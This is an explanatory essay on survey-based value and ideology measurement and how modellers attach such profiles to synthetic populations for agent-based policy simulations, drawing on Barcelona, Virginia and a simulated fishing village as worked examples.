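Suppose a neighbour rates every portrait one step lower than the woman in the table. Her raw universalism score is 4.0 instead of 5.0, but her average is also one point lower, so her centred scores are the same as the woman's. Schwartz recommends correcting for this difference because some people call nearly everything important and others avoid the top of the scale. Researchers should also measure the relative importance of values because values influence behaviour through trade-offs.

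The neighbour might just care less about all of it, though. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) argue that people with high average ratings may be more "value-guided" in general. In the 2012 data, a person's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centring cut the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11, but reduced the one between tradition and religiosity only from 0.33 to 0.30.

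A habit of giving favourable answers could also produce these correlations by raising both sets of scores, since the well-being questions use rating scales too. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, compared the two methods on simulated data. Centring recovered the values more accurately when the answers contained a common component, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concludes that either method can cause bias and that no general rule is possible.

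For a simulation, the best choice probably depends on what the agents have to decide. If they choose between options that serve different values, their priorities matter most, which favours centring. If they weigh a value against something outside the profile, such as the price of a new washing machine, the value's overall strength matters too, and centring removes part of that information. A modeller who uses the negative score for power (−1.5) as a weight will make the agent avoid power, although the respondent said only that she cares about it less than about other things.

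### The new questionnaire

Round 12 of the European Social Survey replaced the 21 portraits with 20 new ones. As Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, the survey is moving from interviews to questionnaires that people fill in themselves. Most old portraits had two sentences, so a respondent could agree with one and not the other. Nearly all the new ones have a single sentence, and the wording no longer depends on the respondent's sex.

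Sommer and colleagues warn that the change rules out direct comparison of old and new scores, although they expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable. The old tradition score combined following customs with being humble, whereas the new scale lists humility separately and leaves tradition with one item. Stimulation and hedonism also have only one item each. A fall in the tradition score between Rounds 11 and 12 is therefore not enough reason for a modeller to program agents to become less traditional.

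### Materialists, post-materialists and everyone in between

The short version of Inglehart's index lists four goals for the respondent's country: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. Respondents pick the two most important, in order. Someone who picks the first two goals on the list is classed as a materialist, someone who picks the last two as a post-materialist, and someone who picks any other pair as mixed. A longer version has twelve goals. Aguilera and colleagues record materialism on a scale from 1 to 7.

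Schwartz's main criticism is that the answers depend on current events. He cites a study by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A model based on a survey taken during high inflation could therefore simulate residents who worry about their bills for the next thirty years.

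The index also measures personal values only indirectly, since it asks about goals for a country. Both a tolerant person and an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might choose free speech. Schwartz compared the index with the values in his own theory in 11 samples from seven countries and found that the two materialist items were closely related in only five. In Israel, conservative respondents were the keenest on giving people more say, possibly because they opposed the government of the day.

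Schwartz was proposing a rival questionnaire at the time, but his evidence also supports part of the index. The two post-materialist items were closely related in eight of the 11 samples. In nine, both were positively associated with self-direction and universalism and negatively with power and security. He grants that the index is short, based on theory and apparently easy to understand, and that it correlates with many things social scientists study. He also grants that there are persuasive arguments that it captures an important change in Western values, and he recommended including the four items in the first rounds of the European Social Survey. For policy models, the focus on national goals can be an advantage, since a resident's support for a tariff may depend on what she wants from the government as well as from her own life. The prices item is the weak part of the index, and a modeller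 can check how much a result depends on it.

### Left, right and support for movements

Ideology scores require less calculation. Aguilera and colleagues record where people place themselves and their parents on a political spectrum from 1 to 8. The European Social Survey's left–right scale runs from 0 to 10 and the World Values Survey's from 1 to 10, so anyone who combines sources has to convert them first:

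rescaled position = (answer − lowest point) ÷ (highest point − lowest point)

An answer of 7 is 86% of the way along the Catalan scale but 70% of the way along the 0–10 scale. The formula puts the numbers on one range, but "left" may still mean different things in different places.

Left–right placement also leaves out many political views. Catalan parties on both the left and the right support independence, so a resident's placement is a poor guide to her view of it. Aguilera and colleagues therefore code support for independence separately, along with capitalism, socialism, communism, feminism, ecologism, multiculturalism and religion. The possible answers for each are agreement, disagreement and indifference.

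These codes are categories, not points on a scale. If agreement is 1, disagreement 2 and indifference 3, an average of 2 could mean that everyone in a town opposes feminism, or that half support it and half don't care. This isn't a problem for a method that treats the numbers as labels, but it would be for a formula that multiplies them by weights.

### How much error a score contains

Researchers often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a value's items correlate. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and a common minimum is 0.7. In the 2012 data, only achievement met this threshold, at 0.72. Universalism had 0.60, power 0.48 and tradition 0.40. The lowest figure in any country was 0.15, for tradition in Denmark.

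GESIS and Schwartz defend the low figures by arguing that the items deliberately cover different parts of a value. A person can be humble without following family customs, for example. Repeat tests support this defence by showing that people's answers are fairly stable, even if the items for one value don't always go together. When German students answered a portrait questionnaire twice, six weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores was 0.80 for tradition and ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for the other values.

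The difference matters more in a simulation than in an ordinary survey report, because a model acts on individual scores. The typical error in one person's score is

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Tradition scores have a standard deviation of 1.03, so the error is 0.80 if alpha is the right measure of reliability and 0.46 if the repeat test is. With an error of 0.80, the woman in the table, who scored 4.0, might easily have a true score of 3.2 or 4.8. Errors largely cancel out in a town's average, but they make residents look more different from one another than they are. A modeller who copies survey records into agents will copy that false variation too.

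Longer questionnaires give more internally consistent scores. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reports an average alpha of 0.57 for the 21-item version, 0.64 for a 40-item version and 0.77 for the revised 57-item version. Most people need 4 to 8 minutes for the longest version and 2 to 5 for the shortest. The extra time is probably acceptable for a council that pays for its own survey.

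GESIS treats refusals and "don't know" answers as **missing**, and its table of item averages covers 50,560 of the 54,673 respondents. Aguilera and colleagues delete missing values instead of estimating them. This is reasonable when there are few gaps, but it can exclude many people when a profile uses many questions. If 1% of people skipped each of 70 questions at random, only about half would have complete records. The gaps are unlikely to be random, so the people who remain may differ from those who are excluded.

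People may also give answers that make them look good. Across Europe, respondents said they were most like the loyal friend (an average of 5.09 out of 6) and least like the person who wants to be rich (3.10). Either flattering or honest answers could produce this pattern. Schwartz cites research from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to seek approval was unrelated to how important they said their values were. The portraits may also help, because their wording doesn't reveal that they measure values.

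In Round 12 of the European Social Survey, half the British sample had an interviewer and the other half filled in the questionnaire alone. By the end of January 2026, the response rates were 28% with an interviewer and 39% without, according to ESRC's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026). A difference between the two groups' values could reflect the interviewer's influence, but because the response rates differ, it could also reflect differences in who took part.

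### The same question in 29 countries

Scores are comparable across countries only if the questions work the same way in each. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test it in three stages, each stricter than the last. GESIS tested the 21 items in 29 countries using CFI, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. A drop in CFI of more than 0.010 from one stage to the next counts against the stricter stage.

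| Level | What has to be the same in every country | CFI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | 0.892 |
| Metric | How strongly each item reflects its value | 0.887 |
| Scalar | The answer people give if they hold the value equally strongly | 0.804 |

The scale passes the metric test and clearly fails the scalar one. Researchers can therefore compare countries on how values relate to traits such as age or religiosity, but not on their average scores. If Danes score lower on tradition than Bulgarians, they may be less traditional, or they may respond differently to the wording.

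Centring removes a person's general tendency to give high or low answers, but it doesn't correct a problem with one item in one country. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing priorities across countries but also advises against comparing averages between countries, and a cautious modeller should avoid comparing averages. A model of Catalonia built on Catalan answers avoids much of the problem, but the problem remains if a modeller builds models of a Catalan town and a German town and wants to explain their different results by their different values. The 57-item questionnaire has done substantially better in these tests. Researchers can't test the new 20-item one until they have the Round 12 data.

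Wording can also cause problems within one country. Sommer and colleagues describe interviews in Arabic, German and Russian with 21 people in Germany about how they understood the new items. Most had no difficulty, but some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves before the war or now, and which state was meant in the item about a strong state. The developers added the word "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" means the one where the respondent lives.

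### Cutting scores into types

Many models replace scores with a few types, like the four profiles of La Seu. The woman in the table would probably be classed as an environmentalist, and the model would lose her equally high score on security. Types also exaggerate small differences. With a cut-off at +1.0, two residents who score +0.9 and +1.1 on universalism would behave differently all year, although the gap between them is well within measurement error.

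Inglehart's mixed group is the clearest example of this loss. One person may choose order and more say in government, while another chooses lower prices and free speech. The index puts both in the mixed group even though they have no choices in common.

Scoring more values separately doesn't always help, though. In the German data, the estimated correlation between the values behind the power and achievement items was 0.98, and between those behind the tradition and conformity items it was 0.92. If an agent has a separate score for each of these values, the difference between the two scores in a pair may be mostly noise. Schwartz regards the circle of values as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many or as few parts as is useful, and suggests combining neighbouring values when reliability is low. Merging the ten values into the four sides of the circle loses some detail but keeps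 the scores continuous, so it seems a better first step than sorting people into types.

### General values or values made for the policy

A modeller can start from a general theory of values, such as Schwartz's, or define values for one policy, such as price, taste, ethics and health in the diet model. Melnyk and colleagues find no systematic approach to using theories of value in agent-based models, so the choice depends on the model's purpose.

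Large surveys already record general values alongside age, income and education. A modeller can use the same profile for a water tariff and a housing subsidy, and can check the results against the pattern that Schwartz's circle predicts. The weakness of general values is that they are not specific to the decision being modelled. Universalism, for example, covers equality, tolerance and nature, and the woman in the table gave those three portraits 5, 4 and 6. Mainly the last matters for a model of water use. The 57-item questionnaire has a separate score for concern for nature, so a modeller can be more specific while still using Schwartz's theory.

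Values defined for a specific policy relate more closely to the decisions people will make, but they usually require a new survey and can have the same fault as Inglehart's prices item. If residents say low bills matter to them in a year when bills have doubled, their answer partly reflects the increase. A tariff that changes bills would then change the "value" the modeller was using to predict the tariff's effect. Schwartz describes a compromise that keeps the portraits but changes the instructions so that people answer for one setting, such as work or family.

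The length of the simulation also matters, because values can change over time. Melnyk and colleagues report five kinds of value change distinguished by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, including shifts in priority, new understandings of an old value, and entirely new values. A fixed questionnaire can record shifts in priority, but it has no items for values that emerged after it was written.

For a single policy over a year or two, it usually makes sense to combine general values from an existing survey, which connect the agents with the wider population, with answers to a few of the modeller's own questions. In La Seu, the modeller might ask about lawns, bills and whether heavy water users should pay more. Modellers still need to test how well each set of answers predicts water use.

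## Attaching values and ideologies to a synthetic population

Scoring a survey produces value profiles only for the people who answered it, but a city simulation needs one for every resident. A modeller has to combine the survey with census data so that each simulated person's values fit their other characteristics. Aguilera and colleagues designed a method for this and applied it to Barcelona as a proof of concept.

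### The motivational layer

Their agents have over seventy attributes in two layers. The socio-demographic layer has attributes such as district, age, gender, nationality, education, employment and income, along with some details of the person's household and friends. The motivational layer has attributes that might lead the person to act.

| Type | What the profile records | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
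| Values | Inglehart's index; Schwartz's ten values | 1–7; 1–5 |
| Ideologies | The person's and the parents' place on the political spectrum; agreement with movements such as feminism or socialism | 1–8; three categories |
| Opinions | Interest in politics, sport or culture; confidence in the police, the government or the church; views on immigration or squatting | 1–4; 1–4; varies |
| Vital priorities | How important or satisfying the person finds family, friends, work, personal time and studies | 1–10 |

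A vital priority concerns one part of life, whereas a value applies across all parts. Someone can value achievement highly and still say that work matters little to them, if their ambitions are in sport.

Both layers also have a collective level. In the socio-demographic layer, this level describes an agent's household and friends. In the motivational layer, it contains individual attributes averaged over a region, which a model could use to represent what people around an agent tend to care about.

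The motivational layer affects an agent's behaviour only through rules that the modeller writes. For example, a high score for universalism is an attribute like age or income, and it has no effect on water use until a rule makes agents with high scores take shorter showers.

### How a Bayesian network generates a person

Fully describing how seventy attributes occur together would require a table with a row for every possible combination. Even if each attribute had only two possible values, the table would need 2⁷⁰ rows, more than a billion trillion. A **Bayesian network** is a compact substitute. It consists of a diagram, with arrows between attributes that depend directly on each other, and a small table for each attribute, giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the attributes that point to it. The arrows may not form a loop. *A Bayesian network approach for population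 synthesis* (Sun and Erath, 2015) introduced such networks as a way to generate agents for simulations.

Here is an invented network with three attributes, in which age points to education and education points to support for feminism.

| Attribute | Depends on | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 45 | Nothing | 50% |
| Has a degree | Age | 60% if under 45, 30% if older |
| Agrees with feminism | Degree | 80% with a degree, 50% without |

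To create an agent, a program draws an age, then an education level using the probabilities for that age, then an opinion using the probabilities for that education level. If half of the agents are under 45, 60% of those have a degree, and 80% of agents with degrees agree with feminism, then about 24% of a large population will be under 45, have a degree and agree with feminism (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). *Generate Descriptive Social Networks for Large Populations from Available Observations* (2020) follows the same procedure, in which each attribute drawn changes the probabilities of those that depend on it.

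In the network, 68% of the younger agents agree with feminism and only 59% of the older ones, because more of the younger ones have degrees. There is no arrow from age to feminism, which means that age makes no difference among people with the same education. Graduates of 25 and 70 are equally likely to agree. Statisticians call this **conditional independence**, and it keeps the network small. If no attribute has more than two arrows pointing to it, seventy yes-or-no attributes need at most 280 probabilities. However, conditional independence is an assumption about people that can be wrong.

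The arrows don't establish causes. In the invented network, an arrow from education to age would fit the data as well as one from age to education. Aguilera and colleagues describe the arrows in their network as causal relations, but surveys taken at one point in time usually can't establish causation. This matters if the agents change during the simulation. The Barcelona network has an arrow from having children at home to hedonism, which is enough to give parents a realistic hedonism score at the start, but not to decide what should happen to an agent's hedonism when a child is born in year three.

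### Joining the Barcelona sources

Aguilera and colleagues used five sources.

| Source | Year | People | Smallest area | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City open data | 2022 | 1,600,000 | Neighbourhood | Aggregate tables |
| Census sample (IPUMS) | 2011 | 120,000 | Municipality | Individual records |
| Fundació Bofill panel on inequality | 2012 | 1,500 | Census section | Individual records |
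| Barcelona values survey | 2021 | 1,300 | District | Individual records |
| Catalonia values survey | 2023 | 3,100 | Region | Individual records |

Aggregate tables give totals for one attribute or for combinations of two or three. Individual records show which answers belong to the same person, so they contain much more information about how attributes are related.

The merging procedure goes as follows:

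1. Find the attributes that all the sources share, such as age, gender and nationality. These are the **core**.
2. Choose the richest source, which may be the largest, the most detailed or the most recent, depending on the study.
3. Draw the arrows between the core attributes, or let an algorithm find them in the richest source, and estimate their probabilities from that source.
4. Fix this part of the network. Then attach the other attributes of each source, allowing arrows from the core to them and among attributes of the same source. Delete any new arrow that runs between core attributes or points into the core.
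5. Estimate the probabilities of the attached attributes from the source that contains them.

Fixing the core prevents a small survey from changing the make-up of the city. If the values survey includes too many graduates, the simulated city still has the same share of graduates as the census. The survey supplies only the relationship between having a degree and, say, supporting feminism.

When an algorithm found the arrows, the census sample was the richest source of them because it was by far the largest. It was also the oldest, dating from 2011, when about one in five people in Spain's labour force was unemployed. A population built around it may therefore combine the job market of the financial crisis with the values of 2021. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that combining data from different years is a significant assumption.

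The agents are all aged 15 to 74 because the values surveys cover only those ages. A model of Barcelona's water use or health care would therefore lack the oldest residents, who are likely to be concerned about security according to both Inglehart's and Schwartz's accounts.

### The learnt network and the hand-built one

Aguilera and colleagues built two versions of the network. The **learnt** version uses only the four sources with individual records. An algorithm called hill climbing chooses the arrows. At each step, it makes the single change, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow, that most improves the fit. It stops when no single change helps, so it can miss a better network that would take several changes to reach.

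In the resulting network, most of the demographic attributes depend on age, and people's friends resemble them in age, gender and education. Arrows run from parents' ideology to the person's own, from nationality to religion and opinions on Catalan independence, and from employment status to satisfaction with work and money. The researchers take the match with their expectations as a sign that the model works properly, but this is weak evidence because a network can have sensible arrows and still have badly estimated probabilities.

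In the **hand-built** version, the researchers drew the arrows themselves. The core attributes point to all the others, and the district or neighbourhood points to everything for which there are local data. This version can use the city's aggregate tables, which cover the whole population and are eleven years newer than the census sample. But it can contain only the relationships that the researchers' assumptions allow. If only the core attributes pointed to the values, two values would be related only as far as attributes such as age and district explained both. Most of the opposition between self-direction and conformity, for example, could disappear unless the researchers drew an arrow between them.

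Aguilera and colleagues want to find out which version represents each source best and combine them in a hybrid. They chose Bayesian networks because these are easy to inspect and extend. They accept that other methods are now more technically accurate, but they give priority to merging the sources. Deep learning may handle many attributes better, but Roxburgh and colleagues point out that it needs a lot of data, and surveys of psychological attributes tend to be small. *SemaPop* (2026) combines statistical synthesis with personas that a language model derives from surveys.

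### Eleven people per cell

The Barcelona values survey has about 1,300 respondents. Suppose a modeller lets a value depend on district, age and gender, with 10 districts, 6 age bands and 2 genders. That makes 120 cells, with an average of 1,300 ÷ 120 = 10.8 respondents in each. The standard error of a share estimated from one cell is

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ respondents)

If half the people in a cell hold the value, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10.8) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 35% or 65%.

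With 120 cells, some of the estimates will be much further off. If exactly half the residents in every cell held the value and each cell had 11 respondents, about 27 cells would show a share below 28% or above 72% by chance. A map of the simulated city would show young women caring strongly about nature in one district and hardly at all in the next, and a council might plan its publicity campaign around the difference.

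The size of the synthetic population hides this error. With 1.6 million agents, each cell contains about 13,000, so the simulated shares barely change between runs. But every run uses the same probabilities, and each cell's probabilities still come from 11 people. To see the error, a modeller can draw new samples of 1,300 from the survey records, with repeats allowed, rebuild the network from each sample, and compare the simulation results.

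Using only age and gender gives 12 cells of about 108 respondents each and reduces the standard error to about 5 percentage points, but the modeller loses any difference between districts that age and gender don't explain. The hand-built network is especially likely to have cells that are too small, because it has arrows from the core and the territory to everything else.

Von Hoene, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Transferability of a Synthetic Population Generation Approach*, found that grouping people by more characteristics can make a synthetic population less accurate. They used a survey of 4,508 Americans from early 2021 to assign COVID-19 vaccination intentions to the 6.7 million simulated adults of Virginia, then compared the results with the share actually vaccinated in 1,592 small areas by the end of that year. One of their methods assigned intentions by demographic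 cell, a group of people who share the same characteristics. With cells based on education alone, the simulated shares explained 42% of the variation between areas. Adding age and income raised this to 51%, but adding race and gender as well lowered it to 43%.

Small cells may not be the whole reason. Five yes-or-no characteristics make at most 32 cells, so the average cell had about 140 respondents, although some combinations must have been rare. Von Hoene and colleagues point to the weaker influence of race and gender on vaccination. People may also have changed their minds between the survey and December. If some groups did so more than others, dividing the population by those groups would make the forecast worse.

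### Correlations lost between surveys

A larger sample would reduce the error within cells, but it would not help with attributes that come from different surveys. In Barcelona, support for ecologism comes from the values survey and the number of friends from the Bofill panel. As far as the data show, no one answered both, so the network connects the two attributes only through the core.

In a cell of people who are alike in every core attribute, half might support ecologism and half might have at least three friends. Even if these are the same people in reality, the network draws the two attributes independently.

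| | Real residents | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ecologist with three or more friends | 50% | 25% |
| Ecologist with fewer friends | 0% | 25% |
| Not an ecologist, three or more friends | 0% | 25% |
| Neither | 50% | 25% |

As in the real city, half the agents support ecologism and half have at least three friends, but only a quarter of the agents fit both descriptions, compared with half of the city's residents. If a campaign relied on well-connected ecologists to spread water-saving habits, the model would probably underestimate its effect.

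The real overlap could also be smaller than the simulated one. If half the people in a cell have each attribute, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and neither survey narrows this range. The network produces 25% because it has no arrow between the two attributes, so it treats them as independent within the cell.

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. A National Academies text credits Sims (1972) with pointing out that a matched file contains no information about how two such attributes are related beyond what the shared ones explain. Istat, Italy's national statistics institute, calls conditional independence a rather strong assumption that typically can't be tested. The assumption is still "heavily used in practice", according to *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015).

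The assumption is more reasonable when the surveys share many informative attributes, as *Bayesian mixture modeling for multivariate conditional distributions* (2016) notes. How informative they need to be follows from a simple limit. Under conditional independence, two attributes can be correlated in the merged population by at most

largest correlation = √(share of the first explained by the core × share of the second explained by the core)

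If two traits are assigned separately from the same core of demographic attributes, and the core explains 10% of the variation in each, their correlation in the synthetic population can't exceed 0.10, even if it is 0.6 among real people. In the regressions by Von Hoene and colleagues, demographic attributes explained only 4% to 6% of the variation in depression and 5% to 10% in smoking. Values may depend more on age and education than these health traits do, but a few demographic attributes are unlikely to explain most of the variation in people's politics.

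Attributes from the same survey don't have this problem, provided the network has the right arrows between them. The Barcelona survey records both ideology and support for feminism, so its data show how the two are related. When a decision in the model depends on two attributes, the modeller should therefore try to take both from one survey.

If that is impossible, a small extra survey can ask both questions. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) calls the independence assumption "unverifiable" and presents such joint data as the way to relax it. In the example, a sample of just 100 people from the cell would put the overlap at 50% with a standard error of 5 points, which is enough to rule out 25%. A real study would have to pool people from many cells, but even a rough estimate of the connection is better than assuming there is none.

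The Barcelona profiles also omit the values of a person's friends, though they give the friends' age, gender, education and nationality. Real friends may share political views more closely than their ages and education would predict, and a model of how opinions spread built on these profiles would start without that clustering.

### Checks still to come

To compare the synthetic population with the data, Aguilera and colleagues propose one check for single attributes and another for combinations.

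The check for single attributes is the **Wasserstein distance**, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 30% of real residents are materialist, 40% mixed and 30% post-materialist, while the agents are split 40%, 40% and 20%. Moving 10% of the agents two steps, from materialist to post-materialist, would make the distributions match, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A distance of zero means the distributions are identical. The measure suits ordered scales, but not unordered categories such as agreement, disagreement and indifference.

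To check combinations of attributes, the researchers would count how often each one occurs in the data and in the synthetic population, then plot the two frequencies against each other. If the population matches the data perfectly, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of one. This works for a few attributes at a time, but ten values with five possible scores each have about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) combinations, so hardly any two of the 1,300 respondents would share one.

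These checks mostly measure how well the network reproduces the data that went into it, which is a weaker test than validation against new data. They also can't detect lost correlations. The ecologists in the example would pass the check on single attributes perfectly, and the combination couldn't be plotted because no source contains it. The checks can't fully settle the problem of the different years either, although Aguilera and colleagues hope they will. If the city changed between 2011 and 2023, no single population can match all the sources.

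The paper describes the two networks but leaves the checks to future work. Its project materials are in a public GitHub repository named Population-Synthesis. *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts* (Aguilera, 2025), a summary of the wider project from a year later, still lists the population method as under development. It gives no validation results either, so the accuracy of the Barcelona population design is unknown.

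### Copying whole respondents

A modeller can avoid the network by filling the simulated city with copies of survey respondents. Von Hoene and colleagues favour this method. For each small area, an algorithm called iterative proportional fitting gives every respondent a weight. If the area has twice the survey's share of people over 65, the algorithm doubles the weights of respondents over 65. It then adjusts the weights for education, income and other characteristics, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match the area's. The program rounds each weight to a whole number and puts that many copies of the respondent in the area.

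Every copy keeps all of the respondent's answers, so the simulated population preserves the relationships between them, including those nobody thought to specify. In the Virginia test, copying explained 54% of the variation in vaccination between areas, compared with 48% for a regression and 43% for the full set of cells. The regression was at a disadvantage because agents intended to get vaccinated if their predicted probability was above 0.6 and otherwise did not, so people with the same demographic attributes all made the same choice. Drawing each agent's choice at random from the predicted probabilities would have kept some of the differences between them.

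Copying was still off by an average of 9 percentage points per area. Its accuracy for depression also varied by state. The researchers used the same national survey for three states, and the average error was 2.9 points in New Jersey, 4.1 in Virginia and 8.5 in Tennessee, which had the highest rate of the three. Matching a state's ages, incomes and other demographic totals doesn't reproduce whatever else makes it different. Filling La Seu with Catalans from elsewhere would cause the same problem, because people in a mountain town may care more about their river than similar people in Barcelona do.

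Copying also produces few distinct people. With 1,300 respondents and over a million agents, each respondent would appear roughly a thousand times, and so would any errors in their answers. The copies have only the attributes that one survey recorded. Von Hoene and colleagues suggest combining several surveys in future, but that would bring back the problem of lost correlations.

### Statistical matching

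Statistical matching fills in what one data source lacks with data from another. For each census record (the recipient), a program finds the most similar respondent in the values survey (the donor) and copies the donor's answers. With 120,000 census records and 1,300 donors, each donor would supply answers for about 92 recipients on average.

If the program copies all the answers from one donor, they stay as consistent as they were in the survey. Agents keep the tension between self-direction and conformity without the program having to model it. But the copied values are linked to the rest of the census record only through the attributes used for matching, which can be a problem. *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) joins a European survey of incomes with one of household spending. Most ways of doing this implicitly assume conditional independence, meaning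 that income and spending are unrelated among households with the same shared attributes. A poor household can therefore be given the spending of a much richer one that looks like it on those attributes.

Matching and the Barcelona network thus lose the same correlations between surveys, but in the network a modeller can see the missing arrow and add it if joint data become available. Matching is safer for keeping the many answers of one survey together, because it doesn't need to estimate how they depend on each other.

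### Assigning types and group profiles

The simplest method is to give each agent one of a few value types, as in La Seu. If four types depend only on three income groups, the modeller has to estimate just nine independent shares. If the 1,300 respondents divide evenly among the income groups, the estimated share of a type that makes up a quarter of its group has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for the small cells. Types always lose some detail, and this method also loses any correlation between type and age, district or household size that income does not explain.

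Types and group profiles may be the only option for people whom surveys miss. Barcelona counted 1,063 people sleeping rough in 2022. A random sample of 1,300 of the city's 1.6 million residents would be expected to include fewer than one of them, even if interviewers could find them. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, plan to generate a homeless population with a similar probabilistic method, using data that charities collect each year. They would take its priorities from interviews and earlier reports, in which bodily health and safety rank equally with relationships and control over one's surroundings, and above play and imagination. Each agent's priorities would vary somewhat around this common profile.

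The amount of variation is a guess unless there are enough interviews to measure it. With too little variation, all simulated homeless people would respond to a policy in the same way, although one real person may want a shelter bed and another may avoid social services altogether.

Modellers can also infer agents' motives from behaviour, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a model of health care for homeless people in Barcelona to estimate how much different agents trust social workers. The method needs no questionnaire, but a low estimate of trust may partly reflect other reasons for staying away, such as an office that is too far to reach. A policy that builds trust would then look more effective in the model than it is in practice.

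## Turning a value profile into choices

A program can't determine from a high universalism score alone which actions serve universalism, and people with identical scores can disagree about that. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Simulations with Values*, describe, for example, two people who both want to protect the environment. One buys an electric car because it emits less on the road than a petrol car. The other believes the chemicals in its batteries do more damage and takes public transport instead.

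A modeller has to specify which actions serve which values. The modeller also needs rules for what an agent does when its values conflict and for when it consults its values at all, since people rarely think about their values during routine activities such as brushing their teeth.

### Value trees

Heidari and colleagues link values to actions with **value trees**. The root of each tree is one of Schwartz's ten values, the branches are narrower versions of it, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. In their simulated fishing village, universalism leads to equality and then to donating money to the village council, while power leads to wealth and then to keeping the money. The simulation includes four of the ten values and three kinds of decision.

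| Value | Jobs that serve it (examples) | Village events | Donations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Mayor, captain | Organise a commercial event, or attend any event | Give nothing |
| Self-direction | Mayor, work outside the village | Organise any event | Give nothing |
| Universalism | Fisher, captain, carer for the elderly | Organise a free event | Give to the council |
| Tradition | Mayor, fisher, factory worker, unemployed | Attend any event | Give to the council |

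The trees ground the village's values in specific actions, and a different modeller could easily draw them differently. Fishing counts as universalism here because it connects people with nature, though many people who care about nature would rather not catch fish. Heidari and colleagues observe that earlier researchers translated Schwartz's values "according to their taste". Their framework gives the translation a standard form, which makes it easier to inspect, but the modeller still chooses the content.

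People with different views can have different branches of a tree. The person with the electric car has the branch that leads to buying one, and the person on the bus doesn't. An action can also belong to several trees, but it counts only towards the value the agent was trying to satisfy. A villager who becomes captain to satisfy universalism, for example, does not also satisfy power. This makes value satisfaction easy to track, but it is psychologically odd, because a mayor who took the job out of respect for tradition presumably enjoys the authority too.

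### How important each value may be

Each value gets an importance score from 0 to 100, which represents how often the agent needs to satisfy it. A value scored 0 plays no part in the model. Heidari and colleagues limit which scores can go together so that they fit Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values may differ by at most 20 points, values two places apart by at most 40, and so on around the circle. The scores of two opposite values must add up to between 90 and 110. If universalism is at 70, power must be between 20 and 40, and universalism's neighbours, benevolence and self-direction, must be between 50 and 90.

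Real survey answers don't always stay within these limits. The simplest conversion sets the lowest possible answer on the European Social Survey's scale to 0 and the highest to 100. On that scale, the average European in the 2012 data scores about 51 for power and 76 for security, a difference of 25 between neighbours on the circle. The invented resident of La Seu in the scoring table scores 80 for security and 70 for self-direction, which are opposites, so their total of 150 is far above the limit. Schwartz's theory allows such answers.

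Modellers can loosen the limits, since the 20 points are a preference of Heidari and colleagues, not a finding. They can also drop the limits if the profiles come from a survey, because the answers already reflect any tension respondents feel between opposite values. Forcing those answers into the permitted range would replace data with theory. The limits are more useful for inventing profiles when there is no survey.

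### Tanks that drain and refill

An agent that always acted on its most important value would never do anything else. Heidari and colleagues avoid this by giving each value a water tank. The level in the tank, from 0 to 100, is how satisfied the value is at the moment, and the importance score marks the level below which the agent wants more. Every tank loses 5 units per time step. An action that serves the value refills it:

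amount added = (100 − importance) × size of the action

Choosing a job has size 1, organising an event 2, and attending an event or donating 0.2. For an agent with universalism at 70 and power at 20, a job chosen for universalism adds 30 units to that value's tank, and a job chosen for power adds 80. If each tank was at its mark, the job fills it to the top. The tanks then drain by 5 units per step, so universalism is back at 70 after 6 steps and power is back at 20 after 16. The agent pursues both values but has to act on universalism far more often.

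Before running the model, modellers can use the formula to calculate how often an agent will act. Suppose a villager satisfies universalism only by donating. With universalism at 70, each donation adds 6 units, so the villager has to donate in five steps out of six to offset the drain, or about 40 times in the model's 48-step year. With universalism at 30, each donation adds 14 units, and about 17 a year are enough. Above 75, each donation adds less than the tank loses in a step, so even donating at every step can't keep the tank at its mark.

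At each step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. List the actions that are possible now. If there is only one, do it.
2. Work out how urgent each value is.
3. Keep only the actions that serve the most urgent value. If two values are almost equally urgent, keep the actions that serve either.
4. Choose among the remaining actions using goals, norms or other motives.

Urgency is the shortfall as a percentage of the importance score:

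urgency = 100 × (importance − level) ÷ importance

A positive number means the tank is below its mark. The table shows the same agent from the moment both tanks are full, assuming it does nothing for either value.

| Steps | Level of both tanks | Urgency of universalism (importance 70) | Urgency of power (importance 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 70 | 0 | −250 |
| 10 | 50 | 29 | −150 |
| 16 | 20 | 71 | 0 |
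| 18 | 10 | 86 | 50 |

Once power falls below its mark, each further step adds 25 points to its urgency and only 7 to that of universalism, so power catches up quickly. As a result, status can be the most urgent concern on some days even for a person who cares little about it.

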